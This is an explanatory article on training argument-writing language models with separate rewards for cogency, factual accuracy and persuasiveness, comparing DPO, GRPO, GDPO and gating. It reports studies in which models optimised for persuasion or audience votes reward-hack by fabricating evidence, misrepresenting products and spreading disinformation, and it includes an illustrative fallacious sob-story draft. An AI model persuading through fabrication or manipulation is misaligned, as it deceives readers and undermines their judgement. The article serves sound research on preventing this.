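# Separate rewards for logical cogency and rhetorical effectiveness in argument generation

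## What are cogency and rhetorical effectiveness, and what does it mean to reward them separately?

Argument generation means getting a language model to write a case for or against a claim. Once a model can write, developers often train it further by scoring its drafts and adjusting it to make high-scoring drafts more likely. If the score measures how convincing a draft is, the model may learn to persuade with bad reasoning or invented evidence. Several researchers have therefore proposed scoring an argument's logic, the truth of its claims and its effect on readers separately, and using those scores as distinct rewards, penalties or limits in training.

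An invented example shows how logic and effect come apart. A town council is about to vote on lowering the speed limit on Mill Road from 30 to 20 miles an hour. One draft in favour reads:

> Over five years, cars hit eleven pedestrians on Mill Road. In nine of those collisions, the car was going over 20 miles an hour. Pedestrians are less likely to die when hit by a slower car. The new limit would add about forty seconds to the drive. The council should adopt it.

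Another draft for the same side reads:

> Last spring Anna, who was seven, set off down Mill Road to school. She never came home. Her mother still hears the cars go past every morning. Anyone who votes against the new limit has decided that forty seconds is worth more than a child's life.

The first draft is dull, but its reasons bear on the conclusion and together give it decent support. The second offers one death as evidence, without giving the car's speed or even mentioning that a car hit her, and ends by attributing to opponents a view that hardly any of them hold. Logic textbooks call these moves appeal to pity, misleading vividness, and attack on the person.

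Suppose ten residents read both drafts and seven find the one about Anna more convincing. A convincingness score, a single number for how convincing a text is, might then be 0.7 for that draft and 0.3 for the other. The score doesn't show why the seven preferred that draft.

Real preference data has the same gap. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They compared human comments that had changed the poster's mind with replies from three older language models. Crowdworkers judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. Nearly all the model replies expressed trust in the poster, with phrases such as the one in the paper's title, while trust was the second rarest of nine social signals in the successful human comments. The comments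 and replies differed in content as well as tone, so the 83% does not measure the effect of tone alone. The crowdworkers were also guessing what would persuade someone else. Still, anyone who trained a model on those votes would be rewarding content and tone together.

### The three main dimensions

Most current work takes its vocabulary from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed older theories of argument and merged them into a taxonomy of 15 quality dimensions. These are overall quality, three main dimensions, and eleven sub-dimensions grouped under those three.

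**Cogency** is the logical dimension. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if, taken together, they make it rational to draw the conclusion. The Anna draft fails mostly on sufficiency because, even if a speeding car did kill her, one death is weak support for a claim about the whole road.

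**Rhetorical effectiveness** is how well an argument persuades its target audience of the author's stance or strengthens their existing agreement. The taxonomy lists five contributors: the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, and good arrangement of the material. Effectiveness depends on the audience, so the Anna draft might move parents but annoy delivery drivers. Researchers measure it either by asking a judge how persuasive a text looks or by recording belief shift, the change in a reader's stated belief between the start and end of an exchange.

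**Dialectical reasonableness** is how well argumentation helps to resolve the wider dispute in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering objections the author could foresee. The first Mill Road draft begins to do this by admitting the forty seconds. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, still used this three-part division when they asked 12 language models to compare arguments.

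The division is at least as old as Aristotle, who defined rhetoric as the ability to see what is possibly persuasive in any given case. He traced persuasion to the speaker's character (*ethos*), the listener's emotions (*pathos*) and the argument itself (*logos*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* explains that he thought arguments persuade by proving something or by merely seeming to prove it, and that a fallacy nobody notices has much the same effect as a proof.

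The criteria for cogency are much more recent. They come from Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, a work of informal logic, the study of reasoning in everyday debate. Blair later wrote in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that all three criteria had drawn criticism and keep a place in evaluation only in much-modified roles. Reasonableness draws most on the work of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who drew up rules for critical discussion. Informal logic also has a definition of fallacy that closely fits the present problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, Mark Battersby and Sharon Bailin treat fallacies as patterns of argument that are more persuasive than their value as proof merits.

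An argument can be both cogent and effective. In the taxonomy, a cogent argument is more likely to be effective, and experts' scores for the two tend to rise and fall together. Appealing to emotion isn't a fault either, since Wachsmuth and colleagues note that *pathos* merely aims for an emotional state suited to persuasion. A third Mill Road draft could open with Anna and then give the collision figures. A developer would want training to produce roughly that draft, but a convincingness score doesn't specifically reward it over the second.

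Asking for "overall quality" instead leaves the same difficulty. According to *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), in which experts scored arguments on all 15 dimensions, the overall score reflects a subjective weighting of the other 14. The score doesn't show how each rater weighted them.

### Why factual accuracy is a further dimension

Wachsmuth and colleagues' definition of cogency requires premises to be acceptable rather than true, because the truth of a premise is often unclear. This is sensible for everyday argument, since people argue about forecasts, plausible guesses and moral claims. For example, no record can confirm that lives matter more than journey times.

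The cost shows up when a writer invents things. Suppose nobody ever counted the collisions on Mill Road, and the author made up "eleven" and "nine". A resident with no access to police records may quite rationally believe both figures, since they are specific and unsurprising. The premises then count as acceptable to that reader, they remain relevant and sufficient, and the argument passes as cogent. The test gets weaker still in simplified wordings. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024)

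 gives annotators a version in which reasons need only be individually believable, so that they "could be true". Almost any competent fabrication meets that standard.

Factual accuracy, the share of an argument's checkable claims that are true, therefore needs its own score. It cannot replace cogency, because the Anna draft would still be a bad argument even if every checkable claim in it were true. From here on, "sound" means both cogent and factually accurate, which is looser than the logician's sense of a deductively valid argument with true premises.

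Accuracy is hardest to check when a model can bring in any fact. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. One model plays the prosecutor, another plays a juror, and each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. A claim counts as fabricated if nothing on the list supports it. This measures agreement with the record, so a true claim can be counted as fabricated if the list doesn't support it.

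### Rewards and reward hacking

A reward is the number that training teaches a model to increase. It can come from a human rating, a fixed rule or a second model that grades the text. In the Old Bailey experiments, the reward is mainly the shift in a juror model's belief. If the juror model's probability of conviction rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the prosecutor model receives 0.6, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Training then adjusts the prosecutor model's internal settings to make speeches like the high-reward ones more probable.

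Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of texts, with one text in each pair labelled "better". The older procedure first trained a reward model on such pairs, then used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train the language model to write texts that the reward model scored higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, now the common method, which skips both steps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra behind it. There is a known formula for the model that best maximises a given reward while staying close to its starting point, and it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. A text's implied reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. DPO widens the gap in implied reward between the better text and the worse one.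 The label "better" is the only information about quality that DPO uses, so if the labeller picked the Anna draft, DPO pushes the model towards drafts like it, whatever the labeller's reason.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and uses numerical rewards directly. The model writes several drafts for the same prompt. Each draft gets a reward, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for it:

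advantage = (the draft's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of drafts with a positive advantage and lowers that of drafts with a negative one. If four drafts receive rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, the last becomes more probable, the first becomes less probable, and the middle two have no effect.

Both methods are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Wei and colleagues trace the problem in persuasion to an underspecified objective, in which the reward depends on whether a belief changes but not on how. Whether something counts as hacking thus depends on the designer's purpose. The Anna draft is a success for a developer who wanted votes for the speed limit by any means, but the same draft with the same reward is a hack if the developer wanted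 good arguments that also persuade.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Researchers who say they reward several qualities separately can mean quite different things. Suppose a GRPO group contains only the two Mill Road drafts. The collision-figures draft scores 0.8 for cogency and 0.3 for effectiveness, and the Anna draft scores 0.3 for cogency and 0.9 for effectiveness.

The developer **scores each dimension separately, then adds the scores** before training, perhaps after weighting them. With equal weights, the figures draft totals 1.1 and the Anna draft totals 1.2, so training reinforces the Anna draft. The separate scores are useful to someone inspecting the results, but training uses only the total, so enough rhetorical effectiveness can make up for any shortfall in logic.

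Adding the rewards before computing advantages also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two drafts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO produces the same advantages, about −0.71 and +0.71, for a group with totals of 0 and 1 as for a group with totals of 0 and 2, although the better draft satisfied only one criterion in the first group and both in the second. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that once the rewards are summed, the training signal does not reflect how a total divides among them.

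**Separate training signals.** GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group, then adds the advantages together. The draft that satisfies both criteria now gets +1.41, while the other gets +0.71. In the Mill Road example, however, the figures draft leads on cogency by the same standardised margin as it trails on effectiveness, so the two signals cancel and training favours neither draft. Exact cancellation will be rare in larger groups. But although GDPO tracks each quality better, it can still trade one for the other.

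A signal can also come from a different task. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the persuasion reward and added a second training objective, labelling claims as genuine or fabricated. This signal is fully separate from the persuasion reward, but it trains the model to recognise fabrications, which is a different skill from not producing them.

**A developer can maximise one quality while holding another to a limit.** For example, the developer might require a cogency score of at least 0.6 and look for the most effective draft that meets it. The Anna draft scores 0.3, so it is excluded however effective it is, and the figures draft wins. The same scores made the Anna draft the winner under one earlier method and produced no winner under another.

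Constraints are easier to state than to enforce in training. Wei and colleagues define their goal as the largest belief shift available while an alignment score stays above a set level, but they train on belief shift minus a penalty of 0.3 for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic that a judge model detects. Even after the penalty, a fabrication that raises the juror's belief by 0.4 adds 0.1 to the reward, so the stated goal belongs to the third meaning and the training to the first. A gate, which gives one reward only if another score reaches a threshold, is closer to a true constraint because a draft that misses the cogency threshold gets no reward for its effectiveness.

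## Why not reward persuasion alone, or cogency alone?

Neither belief shift nor cogency works well as the only reward, though a developer might sensibly want just one, since every extra score costs money to collect and adds its own errors. Belief shift is easy to measure, and if people mostly believe good arguments, a model trained to shift beliefs should learn to write good arguments. A cogency reward gives no credit for sob stories or insults.

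### What a persuasion reward does to accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. It reports three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. In the main groups, each participant chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive chat. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

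To build a persuasion reward, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict from a partial conversation how much the participant's belief would move. In a later experiment, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and this reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a mild form of optimisation, but because the persuading model's own settings never changed, any difference in the chats comes from selecting on the persuasion score. For comparison, the team also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case 9,270 highly persuasive conversations.

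They tried both methods on a small and a very large Llama 3.1 model, which they had already trained for general chat. Selecting replies by predicted persuasion raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but did not significantly increase persuasion (0.26 points).

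A drop of 2.22 points is small, about one claim in 45. Making a model more persuasive also may not always reduce its accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that either method changed the other's effect on persuasion. If the methods' effects on accuracy also add up, a model given both would beat the baseline on persuasion and accuracy.

The same paper reports a much larger drop in accuracy between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. Persuasiveness can therefore rise while accuracy falls sharply. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed in training, and nothing shows that it rewarded persuasion, so the comparison doesn't establish that a persuasion reward causes a drop that large.

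The evidence suggests that accuracy falls because the models persuade by making many factual claims, rather than because lies are persuasive. The team gave the models one of eight prompts, and the most effective was an instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the bare instruction. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

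With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies with the reward model also raised the number of claims in the Llama models' chats, by 1.15 per conversation. Models pushed to persuade seem to make more factual claims and to run out of accurate ones.

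Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims themselves added to persuasion. When they told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points and its persuasiveness did not significantly change. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the team controlled for the total number of claims. These results favour separate rewards, since penalizing false claims should reduce persuasion only slightly if those claims add little to it. The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction barely changed how often the model made inaccurate claims.

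The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people's opinions by 15.9 points, but 30.0% of the claims they made were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. People are unlikely to check 22 claims during a short chat.

These accuracy figures come from a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated each claim from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. The ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison covered only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study did not score reasoning, so it provides no direct evidence about cogency. The participants were also taking a paid survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such conversations by choice.

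### Training on the audience's votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, went further and used audience approval to train the persuading model itself. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

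For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on both and voted. El and Zou then trained the model to reproduce the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The table shows the results of text feedback on 1,024 new items per setting. GPT-4o flagged the harmful messages, and a win rate of 50% means no improvement over the original model.

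| Setting | Model | Win rate against original | Harm | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
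| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The harm rose in nine rows out of ten, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less prone to disinformation, so training on approval doesn't always increase harm. The rows about false statements matter more here than those about populist rhetoric, which El and Zou count as a harm partly for its effect on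 public life.

One of their examples shows how the drift happens. The original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After text feedback, the pitch promoted its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description doesn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, not the description, so they couldn't tell invented details from real ones, and an invented detail won votes if it made the case sound nicer.

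Votes from a simulated audience like this are enough to produce false claims, even when no one asks for them. Simulated readers can also approximate human taste fairly well. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, they preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

That check covered one model in one setting. It tested whether people liked the result, not whether their votes would have trained the same falsehoods into the model. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise made-up claims. Simulated readers may also favour text that resembles their own. The harms also depended on how the simulated readers were described. When they were given only an age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood instead of a biography, election disinformation no longer rose on average,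 but populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales still did.

These are good reasons not to use the table to predict how human crowds would behave. They offer less reassurance to a developer who plans to train on simulated readers, because the model will face this kind of audience. Wei and colleagues, whose juror is also a language model, likewise found that rewarding belief shift alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour.

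### Why cogency alone leaves out the reader

Suppose the Mill Road figures were written up as a four-page memo that lists every collision, qualifies every estimate and leaves the recommendation to the last line. The memo might well score higher for cogency than the short draft, since more evidence makes the premises more nearly sufficient, but hardly any resident would finish it. A model trained only on cogency could drift towards memos like that, with strong arguments that are of no use to readers.

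Readers have to attend to an argument before its quality can matter. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) describes many experiments in which researchers gave people strong or weak arguments and varied how hard people thought about them, often by making the topic more or less relevant to their lives. Strong arguments generally persuaded more, and their advantage grew when people thought harder. So an opening that shows parents why Mill Road concerns them may make the collision figures more persuasive than another page of figures would, but a cogency score gives no credit for it.

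If good arguments were usually unpersuasive, a developer would face an ugly choice. O'Keefe's reviews suggest that this isn't so, at least for some basic habits of good argument. He combined experiments that compared messages with and without each habit:

| What the message does | Studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| States its overall conclusion outright | 17 | +0.10 |
| States that conclusion in more specific terms | 18 | +0.10 |
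| Names the sources of its information | 13 | +0.07 |
| Spells out its premises and supporting reasons | 18 | +0.14 |
| Raises opposing arguments and refutes them | 42 | +0.08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small, but nearly all of them favor the better habit. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.10 means that roughly 55 in 100 are persuaded when the argument has the better habit, and 45 in 100 when it doesn't.

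The last two rows apply to the Mill Road draft, which admits the extra forty seconds but doesn't respond to the objection. Going by O'Keefe's figures, that admission probably loses the draft a little support. A model trained on a persuasion reward could fix this by deleting the sentence, which makes the argument less fair, or by adding that forty seconds is about the wait at one red light, which makes it better. Both edits might raise the persuasion score. A separate score for how well a draft deals with objections would be higher for the second edit.

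O'Keefe does not claim that good conduct always helps persuasion or that dubious tactics never work. The studies of named sources mostly used good ones, so the result may not hold for poor sources.

These habits are also easy to fake, which is a problem for training. A model can state its conclusion clearly, spell out its premises and name its sources even when it has invented the premises and sources. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants responded to the number of factual claims, which is a poor way to tell real evidence from fake. Good argument and effective argument do overlap, but a model under pressure to persuade can gain much of the persuasive effect without arguing well.

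### When true and logical wording still tilts the choice

O'Keefe's *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) later collected cases where cogency and persuasiveness do not agree. People judge an operation more favourably when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Both sentences are true and carry the same information, so a scorer should give them the same marks for accuracy and logic. Only the persuasion score differs, so it will determine which one a model learns to write.

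O'Keefe discusses a similar choice, between describing the benefits of taking a medicine and the disadvantages of not taking it. He first thinks the wording is harmless because the underlying reason is the same. He then notices that the wording may change people's choices without their knowing it, which sounds like a standard complaint about fallacies. He ends up wondering whether *any* choice of wording that affects persuasion can be wholly innocent, since people are then not judging the argument on its merits alone.

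Taken literally, that worry would rule out good writing, because clear wording also changes what people decide, usually by helping them understand the argument better. It seems fairer to object to wording when the reader would feel cheated on seeing the alternative. A patient told that "90% survive" might feel cheated on learning that this also means "10% die", but a patient given a clear leaflet would not feel cheated on seeing a muddled version of it.

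Another of his cases concerns misleading by omission. Some studies found that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who overestimate them more are less likely to smoke. A health campaign could leave this mistake uncorrected even if every checkable claim in its leaflet were true. An accuracy score would miss the omission because it covers only the claims the leaflet makes.

Separate scores for cogency and accuracy would catch the invented silicone, but they would miss some ways persuasion goes wrong. A developer who cares about these cases needs another test, such as whether the writer has left out something that would change the reader's mind.

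### Is rhetoric something to trade, or something to keep within limits?

A developer who wants both cogency and persuasiveness still has to decide how they relate. One view is that they can be traded off, so a slightly less cogent argument is worth writing if it persuades many more people. A weighted sum of the two scores suits this view. The other view is that a writer may be as persuasive as they like within certain limits, but no amount of persuasiveness justifies crossing them. A gate or constraint suits this view.

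Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006) give the most developed account of the limit view in *Strategic Maneuvering*. They observe that people in an argument want both to settle the disagreement reasonably and to settle it in their own favour. They call the effort to do both strategic manoeuvring. Arguers do this through what they choose to talk about, how they frame it for a particular audience, and how they word it.

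A campaigner on Mill Road does nothing wrong by choosing her topic, audience and wording to help her win. She could talk about collisions or noise, address parents or shopkeepers, and write "eleven pedestrians in five years" or "a pedestrian every five and a half months".

In this account, a fallacy is manoeuvring in which the arguer's wish to persuade has overruled the commitment to reasonable discussion and led the arguer to break one of its rules. The Anna draft's claim that its opponents value forty seconds above a child's life is an example. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser add that fallacies often pass unnoticed because each has a legitimate counterpart that can look very similar. Pointing out that an opponent has contradicted herself can be a strong and fair move, but it can also be a way of dismissing what she says now because of what she said last year.

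They are optimistic that the two aims will rarely conflict, arguing that moves a critical audience finds strong will almost certainly be reasonable too. This argument depends on the audience being critical. El and Zou's simulated customers could not be critical about silicone, because they had nothing to check the claims against.

Several arguments support the trade-off view. Faults in reasoning come in degrees, and it seems fussy to reject a leaflet that would save lives because it generalises a little hastily. O'Keefe notes that persuaders always have some end, so judging their methods means weighing ends against means. Even philosophers who think manipulation is wrong in itself often accept that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong. A strict limit also seems crude because it gives no credit to a draft just below it and full credit to one just above.

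However, a fixed trade-off rate between persuasion and cogency also applies to cases the developer never considered. Under a fixed penalty like Wei and colleagues', some fabrications earn more reward for persuasion than they lose, and training tends to find them. The persuader also gets the benefit of the trade, while the reader gets the bad reasoning without having agreed to it. For a model that argues with strangers about politics, this seems enough to make the limit view the better default, with trade-offs allowed only in style and emphasis within the limit.

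### Where would the limit go?

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation, which gives a place to set the limit. It defines AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it is likely to have those effects by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

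The definition doesn't depend on whether a model intends anything, which helps because a scorer can't inspect intentions. Like Wachsmuth and colleagues, El-Sayed and colleagues allow appeals to emotion, provided the emotion is relevant to the decision. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is only one kind of manipulation. Playing on someone's guilt to get them to sign a petition can be manipulative even if they form no false beliefs.

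That last point explains why cogency and accuracy scores can't simply stand in for the distinction: the definition depends partly on how the argument affects the reader's thinking. A scorer that looks only at the text has to guess whether a vivid story will help a reader understand the stakes or stop them thinking about anything else, and the same story may have either effect, depending on the reader.

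The obvious objection is that nobody can draw this line reliably. El-Sayed and colleagues largely concede this, calling the distinction "hard to sustain in practice." Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise while shaming a client about his body, which is both rational and manipulative. Where the line falls also depends on context. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser observe that citing a law code can settle a point in court but be out of place as the last word in a public debate, and they admit that the boundary between sound and fallacious moves is not always clear.

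A rule against manipulation can still be useful when some cases are unclear. Inventing a casualty figure or a source is manipulative by any definition. A developer could set a firm limit on such fabrication and use softer penalties or human review for framing and selective emphasis. That would stop the plainest abuses without requiring an exact definition of manipulation.

Whether it would stop enough of them depends on how models respond. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied human and AI persuaders trying to steer people to wrong answers. The AIs made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations, human and AI combined, contained a misleading truth but no false statement. On the face of it, a good lie detector would flag nearly every conversation that contained a misleading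 truth.

There are two reasons to doubt that this would last. The count may be low partly because misleading statements are hard to spot, as the paper suggests. These persuaders also had not been trained with a penalty for lying. A model that loses reward for every false sentence but still gains reward for every mind it changes has an incentive to learn to mislead with technically true statements.

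## Can judges and scoring models tell cogency from effectiveness?

A limit on bad reasoning only works if the cogency score drops when the reasoning gets worse, even as the text gets more persuasive. Human raters seldom score arguments this way. They tend to give cogency and effectiveness similar scores, and they often disagree with each other about both. Researchers train and test scoring models on these ratings, so the models have the same problem.

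### What human raters agree on

The corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues published with their taxonomy contains 320 short texts from debate websites, on 16 issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. Three annotators scored the texts from 1 to 3 on all 15 dimensions. An annotator's cogency and effectiveness scores had an average correlation of 0.81. Cogency had a correlation of 0.84 with overall quality, and effectiveness had one of 0.81.

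Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, built GAQCorpus, a much larger collection of 5,285 texts: 2,100 debate posts, 2,085 answers from Yahoo! Answers and 1,100 restaurant reviews from Yelp. Their pilot annotators had trouble telling 15 dimensions apart, so the team asked raters to score only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, each from 1 to 5. Some raters were linguists with advanced degrees, and the others were crowdworkers, ten per text. Both groups scored 1,138 of the texts.

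The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The 2017 figures are for the two annotators who agreed most. The GAQCorpus figures compare the linguists' average score with the crowd's.

| Score | 2017 corpus | GAQCorpus answers | GAQCorpus debates | GAQCorpus reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
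| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Agreement was worst on debate posts, which of these texts are the most similar to what an argument-writing model produces. The crowdworkers were only part of the reason, since the linguists also agreed poorly with each other in pilot rounds on these posts, at 0.22 for cogency and 0.33 for effectiveness.

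*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) describes a post that three linguists scored 1, 5 and 2 for effectiveness. The post sarcastically defends censorship on the ground that free speech might let people challenge "Our Leader". The linguist who gave it a 1 had missed the irony, while the one who gave it a 5 thought the irony made the post powerful.

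### A halo, or arguments that are good all round?

Some of the correlation between cogency and effectiveness must be real, because good reasons persuade people. But raters are also prone to a halo effect, in which their general impression of something influences every specific rating they give it. A resident who likes the Anna draft might rate its logic higher too.

The 2017 figures suggest something like a halo effect. One annotator's scores for cogency and effectiveness matched each other (0.81) much better than two annotators' scores matched on either quality (about 0.45). If good arguments were simply good in both respects, annotators would have agreed on which ones were good. Each annotator seems to have noticed things in a text that the others didn't, and to have raised or lowered both scores because of them.

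This may be rational, since an annotator who finds a premise weak may expect it to persuade fewer people. Alpha also drops when one annotator is harsher than another, but that difference doesn't affect the correlation between one person's scores. Wachsmuth and colleagues took the correlations as evidence that their taxonomy was adequate.

The annotators seem to have judged effectiveness largely by the logic. Their effectiveness scores had a correlation of 0.73 with sufficiency, which is part of cogency, but only 0.31 with emotional appeal and 0.35 with clarity, which are supposed to be part of effectiveness. The annotators may have had little else to judge by, since only 21 of the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative got a high score for emotional appeal. The corpus therefore has few texts like the Anna draft, which are the ones a cogency reward most needs to catch.

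Crowdworkers separated the dimensions even less than the linguists did. For debate posts, Ng and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.96 between the crowd's average scores on different dimensions. The linguists' correlations were lower, and Ng and colleagues conclude that experts distinguish the dimensions better. They may be right, but some of the gap is probably a statistical artefact. Random error lowers correlations, and an average of ten crowd ratings contains less of it than an average of one to three expert ratings.

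### How much signal is left in the difference?

A developer who separates the two rewards wants to know whether a draft is more persuasive than its logic justifies. The answer depends on the difference between the two scores, which is noisy because the scores are correlated.

The standard calculation treats each score as a true value plus random error. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true values. Suppose both scores have a variance of 1, their average reliability is *a*, and the correlation between them is *r*. The variance of the difference is then 2(1 − *r*), because much of what the scores have in common cancels out. If the errors are independent they don't cancel, and they contribute 2(1 − *a*) of that variance. This leaves:

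reliability of the difference = 1 − (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *r*) = (*a* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If each score has a reliability of 0.7 and the two correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. Three quarters of the variation in that difference is therefore noise, even though each score looks respectable on its own.

Averaging helps if the errors are independent. With four independent raters per draft, the reliability of the difference rises from 0.25 to 0.57. Asking one language model four times is a poor substitute. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays several times each. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

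Putting the 2017 figures into the formula gives about −1.9, which is impossible for a share of variance. The errors in that corpus evidently weren't independent, as we'd expect if there was a halo effect. An error that raises both of an annotator's scores equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the formula can't measure how reliable the differences were. A better test would be to subtract each annotator's effectiveness score from their cogency score and see whether annotators agree on the result.

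The answer also depends on the texts being scored. A model trained to persuade may write more drafts like the Anna draft, where the gap between logic and effect is wide enough for a rough score to detect. Noise in the scores causes the most errors when the drafts being compared are close. GRPO probably produces many close comparisons, because it compares drafts that the same model wrote for the same prompt.

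### How language models score the dimensions

Lauscher and colleagues trained scorers on GAQCorpus using BERT, a small language model from 2018. Their best scorers' cogency predictions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.65 with the human scores, depending on the type of text, except for debates, where the best correlation was 0.55. Text length in characters had correlations of 0.34 to 0.44 with the human scores, so the scorers may have partly learned that longer posts get higher marks.

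They also ran one of these scorers on a different dataset of about 30,000 short arguments, labelled only by whether people would recommend them to a friend. Its cogency and effectiveness predictions correlated almost equally with those labels (0.311 and 0.313). In the reverse test, a model trained on the recommendations predicted human effectiveness scores better than human cogency scores for all three types of text (0.38 against 0.27 for debates). This suggests that the human ratings contain some difference between the dimensions, though the scorer's predictions barely reflected it.

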